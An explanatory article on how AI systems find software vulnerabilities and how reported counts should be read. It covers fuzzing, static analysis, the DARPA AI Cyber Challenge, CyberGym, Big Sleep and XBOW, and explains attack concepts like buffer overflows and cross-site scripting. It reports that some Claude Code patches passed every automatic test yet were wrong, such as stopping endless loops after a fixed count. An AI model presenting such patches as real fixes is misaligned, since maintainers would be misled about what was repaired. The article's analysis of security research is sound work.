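# Software vulnerabilities found by AI systems and how to read the reported counts

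## Vulnerabilities, automated search and the path from candidate to confirmed flaw

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can use to break a security guarantee, by reading or altering data without permission or by making a service unavailable. Specialists have searched for such flaws for decades, both by hand and with automated tools. Since 2024 they have also used AI systems built on large language models, and by 2026 the companies running these systems were announcing thousands of findings. The announcements are hard to compare because one may count every possible flaw that a model listed, while another may count only those that a vendor has fixed. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) collected more than 50,000 sources on the subject and describe the claims in them as "rarely comparable".

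Whether a flaw is a vulnerability or merely a bug depends on more than the code. In an invented example, a program displays pictures whose files each contain a caption, preceded by a number giving the caption's length in bytes. The program reserves 64 bytes of memory, reads the number, and copies that many bytes of the caption, but the programmer forgot to check that the number was no more than 64. If the number is 5,000, the program writes far past the reserved space, over whatever is next to it in memory. This may only crash the program, but at worst it gives whoever made the file control over what the program does next.

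People open pictures from strangers, so this is a vulnerability. If the captions came only from a list built into the program, the missing check would still be a mistake, and it might cause a failure when the list grows. But no outsider could reach it, so it would be a bug rather than a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the rulebook of the main international list of known vulnerabilities, make the same distinction. They define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and under them a condition without security impact should not count as one.

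### Three ways of searching by machine

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. The analyser takes source code, or sometimes a record of how the code compiles, and a set of rules. One rule might be that the code must compare a number read from a file with a limit before using it as the size of a copy. Applied to the picture viewer, that rule produces a warning with a file name and a line number, but the warning doesn't prove that anything can go wrong.

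Such tools tend to raise false alarms. An analyser cannot work out exactly which routes a running program will take, so its designers let it assume more routes than exist. If the viewer already rejects files with long captions when it opens them, in some distant part of the code, the copy is safe, but the analyser may still warn about it. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 alarms from the analyser that the Chinese company Tencent uses on its advertising software. Reviewers there had judged 328 of them false, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. The rate varies widely with the setting. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) reported 22.2% false positives in a sample of 360 findings, though its findings also included such things as code-quality warnings and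 outdated components.

A warning in the right file can also have nothing to do with the flaw. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran seven configurations of three analysers (CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep) on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired snapshots of C and C++ projects. They measured how often a vulnerable snapshot drew more warnings than a repaired one. The tools scored between 0.495 and 0.526, where 0.5 is chance. In one case, from the network program HAProxy, the same warning appeared on the same line before and after the repair, because the repair was elsewhere. A lack of warnings can mislead too, since the tool may not have analysed all of the code. Every Semgrep run reported success, yet in 79% of cases the logs contained parsing errors or timeouts.

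Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program repeatedly on strange inputs. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The fuzzer randomly alters valid files, or generates files from a description of the format, and keeps every input that crashes the program. Eventually a random change lands on the viewer's length field. The overlong copy may do damage without crashing the program, so testers compile the program with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks around memory accesses and halts the program at the first illegal one. The resulting report gives the type of error, the source line, and the chain of function calls that led there.

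A crashing input is much better evidence than a warning because anyone can run it again, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could gain anything from the crash. A fuzzer also finds only bugs in code that its inputs reach. If the viewer reads captions only in files with a valid checksum, random changes will almost always break the checksum, and the caption code won't run. OSS-Fuzz, a free service, continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, serious vulnerabilities have survived in projects enrolled for years.

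The newest search tools are language-model agents. Lbath and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for a system that plans and runs the whole task itself rather than following steps a person has specified. The operator typically gives the model the source code inside an isolated computer, with tools for searching files and for compiling and running programs. On the picture viewer, the model would start with the code that reads files, since outside data enters there. It would find the code that copies the caption and write down the hypothesis that nothing limits the caption's length. It would then search the rest of the code for a check it may have missed, build the viewer with AddressSanitizer, and run it on a test file it has made. If no error appears, the program's output goes back into the model's working text, and the model looks for the reason, revises the file or the hypothesis, and tries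 again. The agent produces a written report, often with the test file attached and sometimes with a proposed patch.

An agent's report can read like an expert's and still be wrong because the model missed a check, three files away, that rules out the flaw. The agent's test can also mislead. If the agent writes a small program that calls the copying code with a length of 5,000, the crash is real, but the actual viewer may never pass such a number. Google's *From finding to fixing* warns that purely agentic scanners often produce many false positives, and that scanning large codebases continuously with the best models costs more than most projects can afford. Lbath and colleagues list much better results. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent, and 94.5% of the reports from a published system running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on one production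 codebase proved true. Both accounts can be right, because companies publish rates for systems they have tuned, often with built-in checking stages, while maintainers, the people responsible for open-source projects, receive reports from anyone's agent.

People combine these methods. Agents run fuzzers, and models filter the warnings from static analysers. In the Tencent study, the best combination of model and static analysis removed 94 to 98% of the false alarms, for at most 12 cents each. "Found by AI" can therefore describe quite different divisions of work between models and other tools.

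### From candidate to known exploitation

Each finding from the tool starts as a candidate, a suspected vulnerability that nobody else has checked. The tool's operator decides what counts as a candidate and can double the number of candidates by loosening a threshold.

The finder, or a firm the finder hires, then tries to reproduce the flaw with a proof of concept, an input or procedure that shows someone can trigger it. For the viewer, this would be a picture file that makes AddressSanitizer stop the program at the copy. This step should eliminate false alarms and crashes that happen only once. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well language models find bugs, counts a crash only if three runs all fail with the same signature, meaning the type of error plus the names of up to three functions active at the time.

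Signatures also serve to remove duplicates, but they do it badly. If the viewer reads captions both when it opens a picture and when it draws a thumbnail, the missing check produces crashes with two different chains of function calls, and a program that sorts by signature will list two flaws. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* accepts this double counting because tracing every crash to its cause by hand would take too long. Sorting rules can also merge separate bugs, as *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes, and so hide a real vulnerability behind another one. Herter and colleagues tested their sorting method on more than 300,000 crashing inputs that came from just 50 labelled bugs. A finder can remove only its own duplicates, because only the maintainer knows whether someone else has already reported the same flaw.

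Next somebody rates the severity, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The finder's tool, a reviewer and the maintainer may each reasonably give the same flaw a different score, because severity can depend on how the software is used. For example, a flaw triggered by a malicious picture may require the victim to open the file on a home computer, but no click at all on a website that makes thumbnails of everything users upload. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS does not measure risk. It also says that when a vendor publishes a flaw without any details, the database's staff assume the worst and score it 10.0, which can inflate counts of critical flaws.

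The finder now reports the flaw privately to the maintainer or vendor. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the details secret for a limited period so that a fix can come out before attackers learn of the flaw. This period, the disclosure window, is customarily 90 days at most. Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Google Project Zero (2019), publishes the details after 90 days if there is no fix, or 30 days after the fix if the vendor delivers one within the 90 days. It grants up to 14 extra days when a fix is imminent and allows only 7 days when attackers are already using the flaw. Of 2,131 reports under the 90-day rule up to July 2025, 95 became public without a patch. Vendors take longer elsewhere. In the records of the Zero Day Initiative, another disclosure programme, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96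 and 119 days in every year since 2016.

While the details of a flaw are secret, outsiders trying to count flaws have only the finder's word that it exists. Within about a week of filing a report, Project Zero now announces that it has done so, but still withholds the technical details (Willis, 2025). A count of these announcements is a count of reports, some of which the vendor may not have judged yet.

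The maintainer, or the vendor if a company owns the software, decides whether to acknowledge a report. Acknowledgement should mean that they have reproduced the problem themselves, agreed that it is a vulnerability and rated it, but sometimes it means only that they received the email. Maintainers and vendors reject reports that are duplicates, or that describe ordinary bugs or intended behaviour. If a vendor tells Google Project Zero that it will not issue a patch, the team publishes the details, reasoning that a flaw not worth fixing does not need to be kept secret. A published report may therefore be one that the vendor rejected.

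The maintainer also writes and releases the fix. The viewer needs only one line that rejects captions longer than 64 bytes, but the fix protects users only once they install a version that contains it. In companies, a patch for client software can take over six months to reach 90% of machines, according to work cited by Lbath and colleagues. In one study, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. Many programmes publish a fix rate, the share of reported findings that have been fixed. This figure means little without a date, because a programme that sent out a thousand reports yesterday has a fix rate near zero, however good the reports are.

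At some point the flaw may get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, an entry in an international list with a number such as CVE-2020-19909. Nearly 500 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can issue these records. They include software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and national response teams. The CNA closest to the product, often the vendor, has the first right to decide whether to assign one. A flaw can have a CVE number even if no fix exists, and one that a maintainer quietly repaired as a bug may never get a number.

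Much open-source work happens on the website GitHub, where a maintainer can publish a GitHub Security Advisory with its own identifier, beginning with GHSA. The same flaw can have both a GHSA and a CVE identifier, so adding a list of advisories to a list of CVE records counts some flaws twice.

The CVE Program's rules include instructions against double counting. Suppose the viewer's length calculation wraps round to a small value, and the oversized copy happens only because of that. The two errors count as one vulnerability. If five other programs contain the viewer's caption code, all six share one CVE number, but if their developers each made the same mistake independently, each program should get its own. Problems count separately if developers can fix them independently. However, if a fix is incomplete, what remains of the flaw may get a second number.

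Publication normally follows the fix or the deadline. Once the flaw and its number are public, the authority has 72 hours to publish the record, and it can withdraw the record later. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE board member Tod Beardsley counted withdrawals among 40,480 records labelled 2025. The issuers had withdrawn 85 after publication and 1,545 before anyone outside saw them, typically because the flaw was a duplicate or turned out not to be a flaw. The count of reserved numbers is therefore a poor substitute for the count of published ones.

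Attackers are known to have exploited a small share of published flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA decides which flaws enter the best-known catalogue of those that attackers have used. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that attackers haven't used it, because attacks can go undetected. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, attacks on previously unknown flaws went on for 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaws.

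### The evidence behind a CVE record

A numbering authority can assign a CVE number without anyone having reproduced the flaw, though journalists and companies often treat the number as a seal of approval. The authority should assign one when it has "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability that is or will be public, and the CVE Program tells authorities to lean towards assigning a number when they cannot reach a clear decision. A vendor that is its own numbering authority can find a flaw in its own product, confirm it, score it and publish the record without any outsider having seen the code.

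curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023) documents a case in which the maintainers disagreed with the record itself. In July 2019 someone told the team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that a very large value for the delay between retries would overflow. The team judged it a "plain bug" and fixed it within two days. Four years later an anonymous person obtained a CVE number for it. The maintainers asked MITRE, the organisation that acts as the programme's secretariat, to reject the record. MITRE refused, arguing that the overflow could make curl repeat requests much more often than the user had asked, and marked the record as disputed. It still adds one to any total of CVE records.

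Open disputes are rare. runZero counted 120 among the records labelled 2025. Beardsley suggests that most records may be basically sound, or that disputing one may be too much trouble for most people, and the count is consistent with either explanation.

A second review by a public body has also become less common. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to aim to analyse every record. Because submissions outgrew its staff, since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to records that meet certain criteria and left the rest unscheduled (NIST, 2026). It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one, so more of the published scores come only from that authority, which in many cases is the vendor.

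### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a search went. Precision is the share of a system's reports that describe real flaws, and recall is the share of the software's flaws that the system finds. AI vulnerability programmes often call precision the "true positive rate", but in statistics that phrase means recall. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of static analysers, follows the statistical usage and groups the term with recall. The survey also shows that researchers rarely measure either quantity. Of the papers it covers, 182 evaluate a tool only by counting what it detected, while 43 give precision and 39 give recall.

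Suppose somebody has planted 80 vulnerabilities in the picture viewer, and an agent sends in 50 reports.

| Line | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vulnerabilities present | 80 |
| 2 | Reports sent | 50 |
| 3 | Reports that reviewers judge false | 20 |
| 4 | Reports that reviewers judge real | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| 5 | Precision | 30 / 50 = 60% |
| 6 | Real reports that repeat another report | 6 |
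| 7 | Distinct vulnerabilities found | 30 − 6 = 24 |
| 8 | Distinct vulnerabilities per report | 24 / 50 = 48% |
| 9 | Vulnerabilities missed | 80 − 24 = 56 |
| 10 | Recall | 24 / 80 = 30% |

In ordinary software nobody knows the number on line 1, so lines 9 and 10 can't be filled in. Measuring recall requires planted or otherwise known flaws, which is why the US defence research agency DARPA planted them for its AI Cyber Challenge. Precision can be measured just by reviewing the reports, and a cautious operator can raise it by holding back doubtful ones. An agent that sent ten reports on the same viewer, nine of them real and distinct, would have a precision of 90% and a recall of 11%. Line 5 also assumes that someone reviewed all 50 reports. If reviewers took only the 20 that looked most promising, the measured precision applies only to those 20, and the other 30 may be much worse.

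## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: a contest with planted flaws

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US agency for health research. Teams had to build systems that would find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. The targets were real projects, including curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the Java library PDFBox. An earlier DARPA contest, from 2014 to 2016, had used simplified programs on an artificial computer design, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge.

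*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the contest. Its authors include many members of the winning team and staff of the company that organised the contest, so they had the complete records but also a stake in the contest's reputation.

The organisers took 24 projects from OSS-Fuzz, adding new ones to it where necessary, and planted flaws in copies of them. The scored part of the final contained 63 flaws. The organisers wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities, because published flaws might have appeared in a language model's training data. A few had not been planted but were found during the preparations. The organisers had a list of the flaws, so they could count how many the systems missed.

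Each system received 48 scored tasks. In 16 of them, it had to search a whole project, and these tasks held 33 of the planted flaws. In the other 32, it received a project and a change to its code, and had to look for flaws that the change introduced. Eight of these changes contained no planted flaw. Every scored project came with harnesses, which are small programs that pass an input straight to one part of the project so that a fuzzer can test it.

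The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. The systems could use the internet only to reach approved models and resources.

### How the winning system worked

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with a system called Atlantis. Atlantis ran two searches in parallel, one based on fuzzing and the other on language models.

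The team had collected sample inputs for fuzzing from OSS-Fuzz and GitHub in advance, and Atlantis matched them to each harness by format. Several fuzzers then ran in parallel and shared their inputs. A language model read the harness, worked out what kind of input it took, and wrote Python scripts to generate such inputs. When the fuzzers stopped reaching new code, a model looked at where they were stuck and wrote inputs to get them further. In the invented picture viewer, for example, a short script could get past the checksum by computing the correct value for each input.

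The other search began with candidate flaws drawn from language models, the static analyser CodeQL and a list of functions that are dangerous when misused. Atlantis filtered these candidates, partly by checking whether any input could reach the code. For each remaining candidate, one agent tried to write an input that reached the suspect line, and another tried to turn that into an input that triggered the flaw. Both could use a debugger and see which code an attempt had reached. The fuzzers used the agents' attempts, even failed ones, as starting points, and passed back inputs that reached a suspect line without triggering a flaw.

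To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a proof of concept that made the program crash or otherwise behave abnormally. Atlantis identified duplicate proofs by comparing the chains of function calls they triggered, and it submitted each new proof immediately.

Atlantis also needed a proof of concept before attempting a patch. It had eight patching agents, two of them ready-made coding tools. The process began with a search for the cause of the crash. An agent then edited the code, rebuilt the project, reran the proof of concept and ran the project's own tests. If any step failed, the agent tried again using the error message. A language model also judged whether the patch fixed the cause. Atlantis stopped at the first patch that passed, but before submission it tested the patch against all the proofs of concept it had, since a patch can stop one crash but leave open another route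 to the same flaw. Unlike Atlantis, three other finalists submitted some patches for flaws they suspected but could not trigger.

A proof of concept earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, because a patch saves a developer more work. A system could earn up to 1 point for judging whether a static analyser's warning was real. It could also earn up to 7 points for correctly linking the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw, or lose up to 7 for a wrong link. Except for these links, submissions lost value over time, falling to half by the deadline.

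The organisers also cut a team's total on each task according to its share of wrong submissions. A team lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were right, 6% if half were, and 13% if 40% were. This seems lenient, because a maintainer might stop reading reports from a tool that is wrong half the time. The deduction still put Trail of Bits in second place ahead of the security company Theori, which had more points before the deduction and 8.7 fewer after it, mainly because only 32% of Theori's patches were correct. Correct duplicates of a proof did not count against accuracy, and the team Lacrosse submitted more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw.

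### The results of August 2025

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final, and DARPA (2024) gives those of the semifinal a year earlier. The semifinal's total of 59 planted flaws comes from slides by Carney, the programme's manager, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

| All systems together | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
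|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws that the systems found | 22 | 54 |
| Recall | 22 / 59 = 37% | 54 / 63 = 86% |
| Planted flaws that the systems patched | 15 | 43 |
| Patched, as a share of those planted | 15 / 59 = 25% | 43 / 63 = 68% |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 15 / 22 = 68% | 43 / 54 = 80% |

Even in this contest, denominators were reported incorrectly. Carney's slides listed 70 planted flaws in the final, which gave a recall of 77%. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised recall by nine points although the systems had found no more flaws. DARPA's page also describes the final's 68% as the share of "the vulnerabilities identified" that the teams patched, but it is the share of all those planted.

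The 86% is the combined recall of seven systems, so anyone who installs only one should expect less. After removing duplicates, Zhang and colleagues credit Atlantis with 43 correct proofs of concept, more than any other team. Even if all 43 were for planted flaws, that would be 68% of the flaws planted.

Some misses had little to do with the ability to find flaws. Wireshark's compiled harnesses filled about a terabyte of disk, which probably explains why Trail of Bits and Theori largely stopped scoring partway through. Atlantis failed silently on every task from the Java library POI. One flaw in the Linux component systemd caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tested each proof only once discarded valid ones.

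The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. The maintainers had discovered and patched one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a set of links, so it isn't the cost of finding a vulnerability. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models during the final, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found. Including the 18 real flaws lowers that to about $5,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years of work on the systems. The $152 figure is also hard to reproduce. At that rate, $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues list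 only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after removing duplicates. DARPA may have counted duplicates or left out part of the spending.

These figures reflect the technology of mid-2025. The teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and Zhang and colleagues report a jump in ability by early 2026.

### How far the recall carries over to ordinary software

Recall depends on how hard the flaws are to find, which the organisers decided in this contest. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on the same projects for up to six hours per harness. Over three runs it found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Many of the easy flaws were easy on purpose; according to the organisers' notes, those in Wireshark, systemd and the proxy program shadowsocks were there to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. Five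 of them were the same kind of overflow at different places in one shadowsocks function. A few flaws elsewhere were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a hacking game, and a programmer could fix these by deleting the backdoor code.

After OSS-Fuzz has tested a project for years, most of the natural flaws that remain are ones that this kind of fuzzing has missed. A fairer comparison might therefore leave out the 34 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 of the other 29, or 76%, which is still impressive. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that result to the language models, which could write valid PDF files or get input past a text-matching rule. But 15 of the 22 were in tasks that supplied a code change. The changes that contained planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, whereas Wireshark as a whole has 4.9 million lines. Someone searching an old project for forgotten flaws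 has no code change to narrow the search.

The scored targets also came with test harnesses, so the systems didn't have to write them. Five tasks without harnesses, including one on the encryption library OpenSSL, did not count towards the score. A flaw had to produce a crash or other abnormal behaviour that a machine could recognise. A missing permission check often produces neither, because the program runs normally but shows data to the wrong person.

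The patching figures need similar caution, because a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code the planted flaws with working proofs of concept. It produced 53 patches that passed, but two experts rejected 20 of them. Some patches for endless loops just stopped the program after a fixed number of rounds. A patch for an image library prevented the crash but gave wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

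Some of the differences could make the contest's figure too low. The same system might do better than it did in the final if an operator could restart a crashed server or give a search another week. Overall, the figure may well overstate recall, but the contest provides no way to measure by how much.

The systems that found the planted flaws also found 25 real ones in the same projects in the same week. Their recall on the real flaws cannot be calculated because there was no complete list of them. Lbath and colleagues class results on planted flaws as benchmark evidence, and rate systems on real software by precision instead of recall.

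### CyberGym and other tests built from known flaws

Another way to get an answer key is to collect flaws already found and fixed. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 such flaws from 188 projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz. In the main task, an agent gets the code from just before the repair and a description of the flaw (median length 24 words). It succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

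The best agents scored about 20% on CyberGym in 2025. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security firm depthfirst. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes scores above 80% as common among both closed and open models. depthfirst argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may mean little, because some of the remaining failures come from mismatches between a flaw's description, its patch and the test.

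The description tells the agent what to look for, so a score of 90% on this task does not mean a recall of 90%. When Wang and colleagues ran the task without the description, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) builds a harder test on this principle, with 920 known flaws and no descriptions. The agent has to find a flaw, prove it and patch it within 90 minutes and for at most $10. GPT-5.4, the best model under those limits, did so in 65.9% of tasks, but its patch also stopped the crash caused by the listed flaw in only 22.2%. In most of its successes, the agent had apparently fixed a different flaw or only part of the listed one. The 22.2% is not quite a recall rate either, because the agent was not asked to find every flaw and could stop after one. Removing the spending limit raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on the listed flaws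 from 15.7% to 26.2%.

The original CyberGym experiments had already shown that such lists are incomplete. When agents tried to reproduce known flaws, 759 of their inputs also crashed the repaired versions. Of these, 35 still crashed the newest version. Wang and colleagues sorted those 35 by cause and found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days.

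Known flaws are also a biased sample. Those in CyberGym are memory errors in C and C++ that a fuzzer triggered, so a system could get full marks and still miss every flaw that fuzzers can't reach. Vals AI, which tests language models, uses flaws from after CyberGym's collection period. This reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers in training, but it doesn't remove the bias. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing results on flaws that became public before and after each model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference.

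## Big Sleep and XBOW: two early agents whose reports were scored differently

Outside a contest like DARPA's, which has a list of planted flaws, an agent's published score depends on who judges its reports and what they accept. For two agents that drew attention in 2024 and 2025, the figures most often cited are 82 for Google's Big Sleep and 1,060 for the agent built by the start-up XBOW. Big Sleep reads source code, and Google sends maintainers a small number of checked reports. XBOW's agent attacks running websites, and the company submitted about a thousand reports to a public platform.

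### How Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite

Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed Big Sleep from Naptime, a framework that Project Zero had announced in June 2024, according to SC Media's *Google's Big Sleep LLM agent discovers exploitable bug in SQLite*. Naptime gave a language model the tools a human researcher uses, including a code browser for looking up functions, a way to run scripts, and a debugger, which can pause a running program at a chosen line and show what is in its memory.

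Google Project Zero (2024) describes the first real vulnerability that Big Sleep found, which was in SQLite, a database engine that many other programs use. The team had noticed that attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that vendors had already repaired, and it thought a known flaw would give a language model a more definite starting point than an open-ended search. So team members collected recent changes to SQLite, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent each remaining change with its description. The agent had to search the current code for related problems that the change had not fixed.

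In the successful run, which used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent read a large change to the way SQLite plans certain queries and made a vague guess that the code mishandled some of the conditions in a query. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent then looked for a built-in feature that would exercise the same code and wrote a new query. The query crashed SQLite, though in a different function from the one the agent had meant to test. The agent explained the flaw precisely only after the crash.

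SQLite refers to a table's columns by number and uses −1 as a special code for a row's identifier. The faulty function treated the −1 as an ordinary column number, which could make it write just before the start of a small array. The agent's copy had extra checks switched on, and one stopped the program. Normal releases lack that check, and without it, the stray write in the team's tests damaged a memory address that the program was about to use, which an attacker could probably exploit. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in early October 2024, on the day they received the report and before the code appeared in an official release.

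Fuzzers had missed the flaw partly because of how people had set them up. OSS-Fuzz's harness left out the extension containing the faulty function, and another harness had an older version of the function without the mistake. The team then fuzzed a program that contained the flaw for 150 processor-hours and still didn't find it. Even so, the team called its results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer built for that target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

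The agent's next well-known SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, affected every version before 3.50.2, so it had reached users. The Hacker News (2025) gives it a severity score of 7.2. Google announced in July 2025 that it had found the flaw before attackers could use it.

### Big Sleep's tracker and its 94% fix rate

In August 2025 Google published a list of 20 flaws from a large-scale run of Big Sleep. It withheld the details because the flaws were still unfixed, in line with coordinated disclosure, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. Lbath and colleagues counted 87 reported flaws on the public tracker by the end of October 2026, of which maintainers had fixed 82 (94%). That is 67 more reports in nearly 15 months, or four or five a month.

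A fix is good evidence that a flaw was real, because a maintainer had to understand the report and change the code. But the 94% is a share of reports that a person had already approved. Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the agent found and reproduced each flaw on its own, but a human expert checked it before Google reported it.

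Suppose, for illustration, that the agent had produced 300 candidates and the expert had rejected 213 as false, trivial or already known. The 82 fixes would still be 94% of the 87 reports, but only 27% of the candidates. If the expert had rejected only three, the fixes would be 91% of the candidates. The tracker would look the same in both cases, although the first would require far more human work. The 94% therefore measures the combined performance of the agent and the expert.

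The rate may also be partly due to how Google reports vulnerabilities. In figures that Lbath and colleagues collected, Project Zero's reports from 2019 to 2021, before language models did this work, had a fix rate of 93%. Maintainers seem to fix nearly everything that a well-known team selects carefully and sends with a working proof, whether a person or a model found it.

### How XBOW attacks a website and checks the result

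XBOW automates penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The company first tried its agent on security puzzles, 104 realistic exercises of its own and open-source web applications. It then moved to HackerOne, a platform where companies run programmes that invite outsiders to attack named systems and report what they find. Some programmes pay a bounty for valid reports, while others, called vulnerability disclosure programmes, generally accept reports without paying.

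HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of possible targets, too many for a start-up to attack, so most of the early work went into choosing among them. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* (June 2025) describes how language models, with some manual help, read each programme's rules to work out which systems XBOW was allowed to attack. They sometimes failed, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. Software then scored the permitted sites on features such as login forms, protections and the number of places that accepted input. It also compared the text and screenshots of sites to find near-copies, since a test version of a site is likely to have the same flaws as the original.

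The agent had no source code for the chosen site, so it had to infer how the site worked from its responses. Like a human tester, it sent requests, looked for unexpected behaviour and adjusted the next request. Suppose the picture viewer is now a website where strangers can write captions. If the site copies captions into its pages unchanged, somebody could write a caption containing program code that would run in the browser of everyone who viewed the picture. This flaw is called cross-site scripting. AddressSanitizer would not detect it because nothing crashes.

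XBOW therefore built separate programs, called validators, to verify the agent's claims. For cross-site scripting, the validator opens the page in an automated browser and checks whether the agent's test code runs, so the agent can't pass just by writing a persuasive report. XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt argued for such checks in a talk summarised in NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, citing "good reasons not to trust language models" that claim to have found a flaw. XBOW says some of its validators nevertheless use a language model.

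Even a validator that works perfectly can show that the code in the caption ran, but not whether someone had already reported the flaw or whether the company cares about that type of flaw. On HackerOne, the outcome of many reports depends on those two questions.

XBOW says its agent needs "no human input", but the company's security team reviewed the findings before submission to comply with HackerOne's rules on automated tools. Lbath and colleagues use XBOW's June 2025 report to date the first agent that found real vulnerabilities without human intervention. They note that the date would be August 2025 if XBOW's result were excluded because of the staff review.

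### What happened to the 1,060 reports

XBOW put its submissions at "nearly 1,060" and gave the number in each status. The meanings below come from HackerOne's *Report States*.

| Status | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The company has fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The company has accepted the flaw as real but not yet fixed it |
| Duplicate | 208 | The company already knew of the flaw, or one fix covers several reports |
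| Informative | 209 | The information is valid but calls for no action |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report shows no valid, reproducible problem |
| *Subtotal* | *886* | |
| Pending review | 125 | HackerOne's staff have done a first check and the company has yet to decide |
| New | 33 | Nobody has validated the report yet |
| *Total* | *1,044* | |

The remaining 16 or so may be in other statuses, or the total may be rounded. Lbath and colleagues describe the 886 as closed reports, of which the programmes judged 72% genuine. HackerOne treats triaged reports as open, however, so only 583 were closed in its sense. The 72% apparently counts resolved, triaged and duplicate reports as genuine. Other definitions give very different results from the same data:

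| What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company fixed the flaw | 130 / 1,060 | 12% |
| The company accepted the report as a new flaw | (130 + 303) / 886 | 49% |
| As above, plus duplicates | (130 + 303 + 208) / 886 | 72% |
| Everything except "not applicable" | (886 − 36) / 886 | 96% |

The rate that includes duplicates is a sensible measure of the agent's ability to recognise a flaw, because the agent couldn't see the company's private records. But a duplicate can be a copy of an invalid report, so some of the 208 duplicates may not have described genuine flaws. The 49% rate is more useful to a company deciding whether to welcome such reports, since a duplicate takes time to read and adds no new information.

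Reports marked "informative" are harder to classify. XBOW says many came from programmes whose rules exclude certain types of flaw, or flaws in third-party software, so such a report may still describe a real weakness. HackerOne says companies also use the status for risks they have decided to accept.

XBOW's fix rate was 12%, compared with Google's 94%, but most of XBOW's reports were very new. Its severity figures cover 885 reports submitted in the previous 90 days, about five-sixths of the total, so many companies had had less time to fix the flaws than the customary disclosure window allows. The remaining flaws might have stayed unfixed even with more time, because according to XBOW most of the triaged reports were in disclosure programmes that had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it.

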